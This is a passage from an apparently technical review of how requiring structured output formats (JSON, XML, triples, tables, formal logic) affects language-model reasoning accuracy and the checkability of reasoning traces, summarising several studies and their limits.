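For most of these models, requesting the format accounts for more of the accuracy loss than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared when the format was requested but not enforced, and in the other three it appeared only with enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of well-formed responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in prose was 61.5%.

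The small extra loss from enforcing the grammar is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' no-harm proof, because the grammar here covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

In a particular model, enforcing the format can still cause most of the loss in accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano lost about 3 points in mathematics when the prompt asked for XML, and 59 when a grammar enforced it. Its responses became much shorter, and it sometimes wrote a placeholder in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5-nano got 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano got 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other grammars. A developer who designs a grammar for triples would face the same risk, since few models have been trained with such a grammar enforced.

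Merely asking for structured output lowers accuracy, perhaps because it changes how much working the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared the lengths of about 110,000 pairs of responses and found that 71% of the structured ones were shorter than their prose counterparts. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the structured response was much shorter or much longer than the prose, although this is only a correlation. Showing the model the grammar or a few examples didn't remove most of the loss in accuracy.

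A format request can also change answers that require no intermediate steps. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with questions that have many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". When the models had to reply in a serialization format such as JSON, their answers became slightly more conventional on average, though the change was clear in only six of the 44 models individually.

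Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested scored higher on average when the prompt only asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each, while GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. The companies don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they trained the models to follow formats without losing accuracy or whether that ability came with general improvement.

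### Large templates and small token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, disputes the idea that the newer closed models are immune. Fan's JSON template was much larger than the two-field template that Lee and colleagues used. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, list every known value with its unit and role, plan an approach, describe and verify each step, and suggest an alternative method, in nested fields. Such a prompt is longer than "think step by step" and requires more work, so a lower score might not be due to JSON. To check this, Fan wrote a prose prompt that requested the same content without the JSON syntax.

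The main test was MATH-Hard, a sample of 100 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, so each problem counts for one percentage point of accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
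| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The longer instructions lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by 8 to 9 points, and the JSON syntax seems to have lowered them by another 28 and 19 points, respectively. Losses with XML were similar. On the easy problems in GSM8K, however, no model's JSON score differed from its prose score by more than 4 points.

However, most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on response length. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses were cut off at that limit. When the JSON had no final answer, the scoring program took the last number in the response. It would therefore have marked many of these unfinished solutions wrong, which may be how the paper can report no parsing failures. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku got 84.0%, which is 4.7 points below its score with the short prose prompt. That is also above the 80.7% for detailed prose,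 so the 28 points that Fan attributes to the format came mostly from the token limit. A fair comparison would give the detailed prose prompt the larger limit too.

By contrast, none of GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Something about producing this template made the model worse at the mathematics.

Fan also varied the size of the template. The smallest had only an answer field, the next added one reasoning field, and the medium one had an approach, a list of steps and an answer.

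| Model | Prose | Answer only | One reasoning field | Medium | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With a single reasoning field, JSON did no measurable harm to any of the four. This also reconciles Fan's results for Haiku with those of Lee and colleagues, who used a template of about that size and found no loss in the same model. The harm grows with the size of the template, but Fan's larger templates also have more fields, deeper nesting and longer instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

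The 93% for Sonnet with the full template is doubtful. When Fan repeated that condition later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. That may be right, but outsiders can't inspect hosted models to check, and a developer who relied on Sonnet's apparent immunity to the template would not have expected the drop.

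In the answer-only column, where the template leaves no room for steps, GPT-4o's score fell to 17%. The two Claude models did fine, so they either solved the problems without written steps or wrote some despite the instruction.

Forced function calling lowered accuracy even more. In function calling, which agents use to operate tools, a model passes information to a program by filling in the program's parameters. A developer can let the model decide when to make the call or force it to do so immediately. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the MATH-Hard problems in prose, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the full template, and 10% when Fan forced it to submit its solution as a function call. When forced, it typically wrote only the parameters, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, it mostly ignored the function and solved 57%. The 10% score is therefore a result of making the model submit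 before it has reasoned, which would also leave an agent's overseer with no reasoning to read.

### Does "spare capacity" explain the losses?

Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity. Keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and required fields uses some of that capacity, and a model that needs all of it for the mathematics has none left for formatting. Strong models, or models working on easy problems, have enough capacity for both.

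Spare capacity is hard to measure before seeing which models lose accuracy. Fan starts from accuracy in prose, but Haiku and Sonnet are almost equal on that measure, at 88.7% and 89.3% on MATH-Hard, and under the 2,048-token limit Haiku lost 36 points while Sonnet lost less than one. Fan replies that Haiku has less spare capacity because it needs more tokens. On the 77 problems that both models solved, Haiku wrote a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet 94. That explains well why Haiku ran into the limit, but raising the limit shrinks Haiku's loss to 4.7 points, which leaves little for spare capacity to explain.

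On MATH-Hard, GPT-4o scored 56.2% in prose and lost 12 points in JSON, while GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% in prose and lost 28. So if prose scores measure spare capability, the two OpenAI models also don't support the idea that models with less of it lose more in JSON.

Fan does better with a broader measure, which predicts a model's loss on one hard benchmark from its prose accuracy on the others. The relationship is statistically significant, but the rank correlation is only 0.50 across 16 combinations of model and benchmark. A second measure, based on how many tokens a model needs for problems it gets right, also predicts losses, though Haiku's truncated responses may account for part of that link. Stronger models therefore tend to lose less, and problems near the limit of a model's ability are riskier than easy ones, but these results don't show that formatting and reasoning draw on a common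 resource inside the model.

Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems to see whether a stronger model would lose accuracy on harder problems. Opus solved 96.2% in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.09). On GPQA-Diamond, Opus scored 4 points lower in JSON, which could also be chance. The drop is significant when the two benchmarks are pooled, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and the result is no longer significant when a third benchmark is added. JSON made no difference on that third benchmark, a set of 500 problems of which Opus solved 28.8% in prose.

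Changing the output format probably lowers Opus 4.7's accuracy at least slightly, but Fan's evidence for a loss is weak. The studies by Fan and by Lee and colleagues also predate the models released since July 2026, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra, for example, loses any accuracy.

### A study that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight datasets and varied the persona that the prompt assigned to the model, to separate the effect of the format from that of the instruction. For each combination, they compared answers to the same questions and tested whether they differed by more than chance would produce.

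The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of format and dataset, because Yuan and colleagues count each pair twice, at significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1. Three pairs showed an effect at one or both thresholds. With 24 tests, chance alone would produce about one or two effects at 0.05 and two or three at 0.1. In one of the three pairs, the structured format did better, with YAML raising the last-letter score from 94.0% to 97.7%.

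"No causal impact" overstates these results. A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few questions to detect one. On a dataset about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% with prose output to 33% with JSON, and this still counted as no effect.

Yuan and colleagues also used conditions in which, given Fan's results, one would expect little loss of accuracy. Their template had only a reasoning field and an answer field, and GPT-4o already scored 94% to 99% on GSM8K, the last-letter task and the swapped-objects task. Fan, too, found no loss for GPT-4o on GSM8K, but found a 12-point loss on harder problems with a larger template. The smaller models in Yuan's study were more sensitive to format than GPT-4o, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was consistently unaffected.

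Across several of these studies, some OpenAI models seem to have trouble tracking a changing situation when they have to write JSON. JSON affected GPT-4o only on the swapped objects task, where its score fell from 99.2% to 96.5%, and GPT-4.1 was sensitive on the same task. Castillo found GPT-4o-mini's largest loss there. In Fan's version with seven objects, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems in prose and lost 24 points in JSON, while the other three models stayed within a point of their prose scores. These results don't show that a notation designed to record the situation would hurt the models, because the JSON here had no field for who holds what.

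### When a template helps and when it misleads

A template also specifies what the model should write about, which can matter more than its syntax. On ZebraLogic, GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 13 points from a structured format. Lee and colleagues read 100 of the puzzles that it solved only with structure and found mostly real reasoning errors in the prose versions. A dedicated place for reasoning seems to have made the model work through the clues more reliably. Nemotron 3 Nano also gained on these puzzles, but for a different reason. Without the format, it started by drawing a table and filling it in before it had considered all the clues, and early mistakes then spread. The JSON format made it reason in sequence first.

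Fan found similarly mixed results within a single benchmark. With JSON, Haiku scored 15 points higher on law questions, where the template made it analyse each option, and 13 points lower on physics questions, which need a chain of derivations.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) uses a template that closely fits the problem. The models had to decide which causal conclusions follow from given information, and in the structured condition they used a graph summarizing the possible causal relations. With the graph, Qwen3.5-27B's score on a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms rose from 77.5 to 86.5. When the work was split over two turns of prose, the score was 67.6, lower than with the ordinary single-turn prompt, so an extra step of prose did not replace the structured summary.

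*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) reports lower accuracy when a model had to diagnose its mistakes in a fixed format. Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from several passages. After a wrong answer, it had to diagnose its mistake and try again. In one condition it wrote the diagnosis freely, and in the other a grammar made it choose one of five error types and state a correction. The answers were unconstrained in both. Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with structured ones, a difference just short of conventional significance (p = 0.059).

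In the structured condition, the model labelled 96 of its 100 first errors as formatting mistakes, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing" and attributes it to the effort of satisfying the grammar. But the scoring required an exact match, and some of the mistakes were in fact formatting mistakes. For example, "Three" was rejected because the expected answer was "three centuries". The structured diagnosis led the model to write "Three centuries", which was accepted, while in the free condition the model identified the problem but repeated the rejected answer.

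Zhou also chose the questions based on the free version's results, taking 55 that it had solved on a later attempt and 45 that it had not, which makes the two scores harder to compare. The study is better evidence about the list of categories than about grammars. If one category fits almost anything, a model may keep choosing it, and the record will look orderly but miss the actual error.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

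The most reliable way to avoid losing accuracy to the format is *delayed formatting*, in which the model reasons in prose and converts the result afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this with two separate calls to the model. The first asked for a solution without mentioning a format, and the second asked for that solution in the required format. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two. Qwen3-8B, for instance, lost 8 points in mathematics and 11 on the logic puzzles when it wrote in the format directly. With two calls, it lost 1 point in mathematics and gained 1 on the puzzles.

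They also tried letting models think in separate text before writing the structured response. This helped in 43 of the 72 combinations but hurt in 11. In Fan's tests, extended thinking narrowed Opus 4.7's gap on the AIME from 5.3 points to 2.3, a difference too small to be conclusive.

Fan tested delayed formatting with a single prompt that told the model to think first and write JSON second. Haiku recovered about 80% of what it had lost, GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%, and GPT-4o did slightly better than in prose. However, the JSON in the delayed condition was much smaller than the full template the models otherwise had to fill in. It closely resembled the medium template, with which Haiku had lost nothing even when it reasoned and formatted at the same time. Only GPT-4o-mini had a sizeable benefit that the smaller template can't explain. It lost 12 points with the medium template and 3 with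 delayed formatting, although the two figures come from separate batches. Lee and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for delay because it used the same formats in both conditions.

The drawback is that the structure no longer governs the reasoning. Suppose the model works out in prose that the key is in the blue box and then writes out the story's added and deleted triples. Its answer was fixed before it wrote the first triple. If it had guessed, or skipped the second move in its prose, it could still produce a complete set of triples, because the conversion requires one. A program would then check a record of steps that the model may never have taken. Changing the last triple to the red box would not change the answer in the prose.

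Lee and colleagues found that models did a similar amount of thinking on a problem whether they would later answer in prose or in a requested format, and that fewer than 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned formatting. The requested format therefore had little visible effect on the reasoning, which continued in the same kind of prose as before. These findings presumably explain why accuracy recovers.

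The conversion may not faithfully copy the prose solution. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second call received the original problem as well as the first solution, and some models scored 7 or 8 points higher on the science questions than they had in prose. Changing only the notation couldn't make a wrong answer right. The second call may have corrected the first solution or solved the problem again, in which case the structured text would contain reasoning that differs from the prose.

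Delayed formatting still produces notation that a program can search and check. If the developer keeps the prose, an overseer can compare it with the notation, but someone then has to read and interpret the prose, which the notation was supposed to make unnecessary.

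## Experiments with explicit state: triples, attribute-value lists and tables

In the format experiments, the JSON had fields for the reasoning and the answer but none for who held what, and GPT-4o-mini lost a lot of accuracy on puzzles where objects change hands. An explicit state adds that field. For each event, the model reads the current state and writes a new one, then answers from the last state.

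```
state 0    Anna: book   Ben: lamp   Clara: coin
event 1    Anna and Ben swap
state 1    Anna: lamp   Ben: book   Clara: coin
event 2    Ben and Clara swap
state 2    Anna: lamp   Ben: coin   Clara: book
question   Who has the book?   Clara
```

Each new state depends only on the previous state and one event, so the model can compute it in a few forward passes. Once the model has written state 1, it never has to return to event 1, but a mistake in state 1 may carry over into every later state.

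### Rewriting everything or only the changes

Suppose seven people each hold one object and make ten swaps. After each swap, the model can write out all seven entries or only the two that changed. Triples have no slot to overwrite, so recording only the changes means deleting two triples and adding two new ones.

| What the model writes | Entries per swap | Entries in total | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
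| Whole attribute-value list | 7 | 70 | 280 |
| Changed values only | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Whole set of triples | 7 | 70 | 490 |
| Deleted and added triples | 4 | 40 | 320 |

These counts assume four tokens for "Anna: book;", seven for "(Anna, holds, book)" and one more for "add" or "delete". With seven people, rewriting the whole attribute-value list takes fewer tokens than logging changes as triples. With nine, rewriting the list would take 360 tokens, while the log would still take 320, because its length depends on the number of changes, not the number of people.

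Of the 70 entries in the whole lists, 50 are copies of unchanged values, and a slip in any of them replaces a correct value with a wrong one. If each entry has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all 70 are right about 70% of the time and all 20 changed values about 90% of the time. But the changed values are harder to get right when the model writes only those. To record what Ben receives from Anna, it has to find the last entry about Anna, which may be nine swaps back. If having to search makes errors three and a half times as common, writing only the changes is no more accurate than writing the whole lists.

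Writing the whole list also makes mistakes easier to catch. Suppose Anna is holding the book, but the model tracks her as holding the cup and writes that Ben now has the cup. The next whole list will contain the cup twice and omit the book, which a program can detect with one rule. In a log of changes, "Ben: cup" looks valid, and the program has to replay the log from the start to find the error. A developer could compromise by logging changes and asking for a whole list every five swaps, which takes 34 entries.

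A correct answer is weak evidence that the whole record is correct. If the swaps are random, any one object changes hands only about three times in ten swaps, so the model can answer a question about the book correctly even when its record of the lamp is wrong.

### Saying what did not change

In the logic version of the key story, a coin in the red box needed an extra rule to say that it stayed there. When Anna and Ben swap, Clara's coin needs one too:

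```
∀p ∀o ∀a ∀b ∀t ( Holds(p,o,t) ∧ Swap(a,b,t) ∧ p≠a ∧ p≠b → Holds(p,o,t+1) )
```

If the objects also have colours, another rule has to state that swapping objects doesn't change their colours. If people can paint objects, a further rule has to state that painting doesn't change who holds what. Ten kinds of event and twenty kinds of property require up to 200 such rules. This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969.

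Triples and attribute-value lists avoid these rules by letting old entries stand, but this makes an unchanged entry ambiguous. If the model doesn't update Clara's entry, it may have inferred that nothing happened to her, or it may not have considered her at all. Rewriting the whole list makes the model restate her entry each time, which adds the 50 copied entries in the example. Even then, the model may copy her entry without checking whether it still holds.

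Indirect effects are more dangerous than unrelated facts. If someone carries a box from the hall into the kitchen, the key inside it is now in the kitchen, although the event description mentions only the box. A record that still lists the key in the hall is well formed, so a syntax check won't catch the error.

### Accuracy after one update and after ten

In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested how well models keep track of changes in three simple tasks. In the first, three people swap places in a line. In the second, they swap what is in their hands, which may be an apple, a banana or nothing. In the third, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. A simulator produced 50 sequences of ten updates for each experiment, and the models answered a question before the first update and after each one.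 The table gives accuracy on the hand-swapping task, where a guess is right about a third of the time.

| Model | No updates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for steps | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B, answer only | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, asked for steps | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
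| GPT-4o, answer only | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, asked for steps | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

All the models understood the task, since they answered perfectly when nothing had changed. Without written steps, Llama 3 70B was guessing by the third swap. Steps helped it a great deal, but they helped GPT-3.5 only on the first swap or two. GPT-4o seems not to need steps, but it probably wrote them in both conditions. The length of its responses correlated with the number of updates almost as strongly when it wasn't asked to reason (0.85) as when it was (0.91). Ten swaps were too few to challenge GPT-4o, so the benchmark is of little use for testing the stronger models released since.

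The steps in this study were written in prose, and the worked example in the prompt demonstrated state tracking poorly because it skipped the intermediate states and gave only the final one. Asking for the state after every swap might therefore have helped more than these figures suggest.

The models did better when people in the line moved by a number of places instead of swapping. Rezaee and colleagues read the responses and found that the models added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because their order matters. They also used a program to check the arithmetic in the responses, and GPT-4o's was the most accurate. They didn't measure how often the models wrote down the right state, or whether people could follow the reasoning.

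In *Statler*, Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment that isolates the effect of when the model writes each state. GPT-3 had to follow a ball under three cups as pairs of cups changed places. It wrote each state as a row of three values, such as [False, True, False] for a ball under the middle cup, so the rows formed a table with a column for each cup. One prompt asked only for the final row, another listed all the swaps and then asked for every row, and the third asked for a new row immediately after each swap. The third prompt worked best, with 100% accuracy after one swap and a lead that grew with the number of swaps.

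The last two prompts ask for the same rows in the same notation, but a model that writes all the rows at the end has to look back for the swap that belongs to each one. A developer who converts prose reasoning into a table afterwards gets the table but not the benefit of having the model write each row next to the step it records.

### A robot with a separate reader and writer

In the shell game, the new state is also the answer. A robot has to act as well as track the state, so Yoneda and colleagues divided the work between two prompted language models that share a state record in JSON. The *reader* receives the current state and a request, and writes code that moves the robot's arm. When the state needs to change, that code calls the *writer*, which uses the old state and the request to write a complete new state. A program stores it for the next request.

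One of their simulated tasks shows the frame problem at work. Blocks can be clean or dirty, a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one, and the robot can't see dirt. In shortened form, one update looks like this:

```
before    cyan block: dirty    yellow block: clean
request   Put the cyan block on the yellow block
after     cyan block: dirty    yellow block: dirty
          cyan block is on yellow block
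```

The request doesn't mention dirt, so the writer has to infer that only the yellow block's entry should change. It sometimes wrongly marked the lower block as dirty even when the block on top was clean. It also invented conditions for blocks that nobody had described.

The researchers compared Statler with Code-as-Policies, which writes code from the history of past actions and keeps no state, and with a version of Code-as-Policies that works out the intermediate states from the beginning at every request. They ran each method on 20 episodes per task, each with 5 to 16 requests, and counted an episode as a success only if the robot handled every request. The success rate for individual requests is in brackets.

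| Method | Moving blocks | Clean and dirty blocks | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 0% (54%) | 0% (68%) | 0% (84%) |
| State worked out again each time | 25% (76%) | 0% (20%) | 30% (88%) |
| Statler | 50% (88%) | 40% (82%) | 55% (93%) |

Statler's gain over Code-as-Policies came from requests that depend on earlier events. On these requests in the block-moving task, Statler succeeded 83% of the time and Code-as-Policies 31%. On other requests, both were close to perfect. On a real robot arm, Statler completed four of ten episodes and Code-as-Policies two. In one episode, a yellow block was under a black cup. Statler's record still contained the block, so the robot removed the cup. With Code-as-Policies, the robot searched for something yellow and picked up a toy wheel.

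These results are good evidence that storing a state helps, but they don't show how JSON compares with prose, because no condition stored the same information in sentences. The method that worked everything out again was also at a disadvantage unrelated to reasoning, as its text often exceeded the model's input limit in the task with dirty blocks.

The evidence for separating the reader from the writer is weaker. A single model in both roles completed 40%, 35% and 50% of the episodes, only one or two fewer per task than with the roles separated. A version given a plain-English description of how to maintain the state, but no worked examples of updates, completed 75%, 45% and 40%. With 20 episodes per task, most of these differences could be due to chance.

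Yoneda and colleagues scored the robot's actions and answers, not the accuracy of the stored states, and they didn't test whether people could use the states to find errors. The design still offers some transparency. In the sample prompts, the reader's prompt includes the state but not the earlier requests, so the state is its only source for the fact that the yellow block is dirty. If that entry were wrong, someone who corrected it before the next request would have a good chance of correcting the robot's behaviour, though the study didn't test this.

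### Triples that a model gathers before it answers

Many questions involve no events. The model has to find and combine the relevant facts, and nothing it adds to its record goes out of date. In *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had models list triples as evidence, explain them in prose, and then answer. When asked whether "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible, a model using an ordinary chain of thought had decided that White was probably a hockey player, although he plays basketball. A false claim like that is easier to find in a triple than in a paragraph, and a program can check the triple against a database.

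With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the triples scored between 0.6 and 5.1 points higher than a prose chain of thought in 11 of 12 tests. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2%. On the last-letter task, it fell from 73.0% to 63.1%, although the older text-davinci-002 lost no accuracy there. Wang and colleagues also built a checker that looked for unsupported triples, gave the model correct ones from a database, and had it try again. For the last-letter task, the database contained the last letter of every word, such as (system, last letter, m), but accuracy still reached only 65.4%. Where the checker raised accuracy above that of ordinary prose, part of the gain came from the facts it supplied.

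In one test, the researchers replaced triples in the prompt's worked examples with random ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly, even when every triple was wrong. The examples apparently taught the model to list facts before answering, and the content of those facts seems to have mattered little. The test doesn't show whether the model ignores the triples it writes for the actual question, because the researchers didn't change those.

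The paper's "faithfulness" score measures how similar the prose explanation is to a text made of the question, the triples and the answer. An explanation that repeats the triples will score well even if the model got its answer in some other way. Looking the triples up in a database does check whether they are true, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

*Reasoning with Graphs* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2025) added a loop in which the model revises its triples. The model turns the question's text into a graph, written as a list of triples, and checks whether the graph satisfies everything in the text. If not, it adds or corrects triples and checks again, up to five times. It then answers from the text and the graph together.

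GPT-4o did better with this method than with an ordinary chain of thought on all eight benchmarks, by 3 to 29 points. The largest gain was on AIW+, a set of puzzles about family relations, where its score rose from 23.5% to 52.9%. All of GPT-4o's scores on that set are multiples of one seventeenth, so the gain is probably from four correct answers to nine. Llama 3.1 8B solved none of these puzzles with the graph.

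The benefit may come more from the repeated search for missing facts than from the triples. When Han and colleagues wrote the missing relatives into the AIW+ puzzles, GPT-4o solved 94% with an ordinary chain of thought and 100% with a graph. The hard part was therefore noticing relatives whom the puzzle only implies. A model could also look for them through several rounds of prose, but the study didn't test this. Telling the model which relations to use also helped, raising GPT-4o's score with the graph from 62.7% to 86.7% on AIW, a simpler set of family puzzles.

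Han and colleagues present the graphs as a way to make relationships explicit, and they use case studies to explain why the method works. They didn't measure how often the graphs were right, and their main example contains a mistake. In that puzzle, Alice has three sisters, and her father's brother has one son and five nephews and nieces. Alice and her sisters are four of the five, so the fifth must be the child of another of the father's siblings. GPT-4o's finished graph instead shows the fifth as the uncle's second child, so he still has too few nephews and nieces. The model checked the graph but missed the error. Its answer of five cousins is still correct, because the extra child is a cousin either way.

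The triples made this error easy to find because the extra child has its own line. But the model had checked its work and missed the error, and a benchmark that scores only the answer would count the case as a success. A program with a definition of "nephew" could have caught the error.

In another example, the question was when a country abolished the death penalty, and a triple has no place for a date. GPT-4o sensibly added the years in brackets after the triples, but a program expecting three parts would then have to allow for a fourth.

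### Beliefs that a solver can overrule

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) used a separate program to repair the record. The entries in their system, REFLEX, are whole sentences, each marked true or false with a degree of confidence. The model generates reasons for and against each possible answer, then reasons for those reasons, and judges whether each sentence is true. It also judges rules, such as "if mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal, then giraffes give live birth". The record averaged more than 350 sentences and 80 constraints per question.

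A constraint solver then looks for the set of changes that removes the contradictions with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing a sentence's label is the model's confidence in that label, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the confidence in the rule. Suppose the question is which animal gives live birth, and the model labels "giraffes do" true with confidence 0.80 and "spiders do" true with confidence 0.90. Only one can be the answer. Rejecting the spider has a penalty of 0.90. Rejecting the giraffe has a penalty of 0.80, plus the penalty for breaking the rule about mammals or denying one of its premises. If each of those has a confidence of 0.95, the total is 1.75. The solver rejects the spider, although the model was more confident about it, because nothing else the model labels true supports it. The example follows one in the paper, but the confidences are invented.

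On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points without lowering overall accuracy, though some individual answers changed. Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove errors, because a set of beliefs can be consistent and false. If the model is confidently wrong about several related things, the smallest repair may be to reject a true belief that conflicts with them.

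A program can measure consistency, and here the answer does depend on the structure, because the solver chooses the answer. The claim that the graph is a "window" into the model's beliefs is harder to support. Kassner and colleagues count a statement as a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. The graph therefore collects the model's answers to many questions, and those might not match the internal processing that produced its original answer. They suggest that such graphs could help users understand and trust the system, but users would need a good way to find the few sentences that matter among 350.

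### Comparing a trace with a known solution

A record can be consistent and still wrong, but for problems with a standard method of solution, a program can generate the correct steps and compare the model's trace with them. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli did this for eight tasks in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), including listing every arrangement of some numbers and combining four numbers to make 24. Each task had its own notation. In the arrangement task, the model had to write a line such as CHECK([1,3]) for each partial arrangement it considered, and BACKTRACK([1]) when it returned to an earlier one.

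They identified eight kinds of fault. In some, the model leaves the problem or skips part of it:

- It considers something outside the problem. A small DeepSeek model counted the letter h in a string of 80 characters and reported one at position 94.
- It leaves out part of the problem. Another DeepSeek model miscounted a list of 30 numbers as 29 and so reported 25 results instead of 26.
- It returns to the wrong earlier point after a dead end.

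Other faults waste effort through repetition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried the same sum in the game of 24, and QwQ-32B alternated between two failed attempts until it ran out of tokens. The remaining faults are working from an out-of-date state, making a calculation or lookup error, and giving a conclusion that doesn't match the preceding work.

Several of these faults are failures to keep track of state. A model that keeps repeating a sum has no list of the sums it has tried, and one that groups points it has already merged is using an outdated entry. A table with a row for each attempt would at least give the model a record to check. Lu and colleagues mention one such method, *Table as Thought* (2025), which organises a model's reasoning in a tabular schema, but they didn't test whether it prevents these faults.

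The notation applied only to the final answer. The models could reason in any form before that, so the traces have the same weakness as other structures that a model writes after reasoning in prose. In one game of 24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations but listed only a few in its structured trace, so an auditor with only the trace would have seen a much shorter search. The traces also don't always show the cause of a fault. A program can detect that the 26th result is missing from the list of 25, but the miscount that explains it appears only in the prose.

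Lu and colleagues gave examples of each fault and did not count how often each one occurred. Their main measurement was the share of correct arrangements that six models found as the number of possible arrangements grew. The share eventually fell for all six, including OpenAI's o3, and it fell faster for the smaller models. They have a simple model of why such a decline can stay hidden on easy problems. Suppose that m of the endpoints of a search d levels deep are solutions, and that the searcher keeps each branch it should explore with probability q. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

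```
p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m
```

With q = 0.95 and four solutions, the chance is 98% at ten levels and 29% at fifty, so a benchmark of shallow problems would make this searcher look almost perfect. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real search one skipped branch could contain several of them.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring transparency, because it checks whether the steps of a trace are correct. But its main experiments have no condition without the notation. Writing out every partial arrangement takes far more text than listing only the finished ones, so the format that made the steps checkable may also have caused some of the missing arrangements.

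## Translating problems into logic for a solver

In most of the experiments with triples and tables, the model both wrote the record and worked out what followed from it. Researchers can instead have the model write only a formal statement of the problem and have a solver find the answer. The main risk is then that the statement doesn't match the original problem.

### A two-premise example

> Every metal key opens the red box. Anna's key is metal. Does Anna's key open the red box?

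In first-order logic, a model might write:

```
premise 1   ∀x ( Key(x) ∧ Metal(x) → Opens(x, red_box) )
premise 2   Key(annas_key) ∧ Metal(annas_key)
question    Opens(annas_key, red_box)
```

The solver adds the negation of the question, ¬Opens(annas_key, red_box), to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Replacing x with annas_key in premise 1 and applying premise 2 gives Opens(annas_key, red_box), which contradicts the added formula, so the answer is "true". If there were no contradiction, the solver would add the question itself instead, and a contradiction would then mean "false". If neither version contradicts the premises, the answer is "uncertain". The solver may also run out of time, because no program can settle every question in first-order logic.

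If the model writes Opens(x) in premise 1 but Opens(annas_key, red_box) in the question, the predicate has one argument in one place and two in the other. A theorem prover rejects this, so the error is easy to notice.

A valid formula with the wrong meaning is harder to catch. Suppose the model writes "and" where it needs "if":

```
∀x ( Key(x) ∧ Metal(x) ∧ Opens(x, red_box) )
```

According to this formula, everything is a metal key that opens the red box. The solver correctly answers "true" for Anna's key, but it would give the same answer for a spoon.

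The translation can also leave out background knowledge. If the second premise were "Anna's key is brass", most people would still answer yes. Given Brass(annas_key), the solver returns "uncertain" unless the model also adds the rule that brass things are metal. Careless naming has the same effect. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "CuteDog" in one formula and "Dog" in another. The solver treats these as unrelated names, so it can't conclude that a cute dog is a dog.

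### An answer that follows by construction

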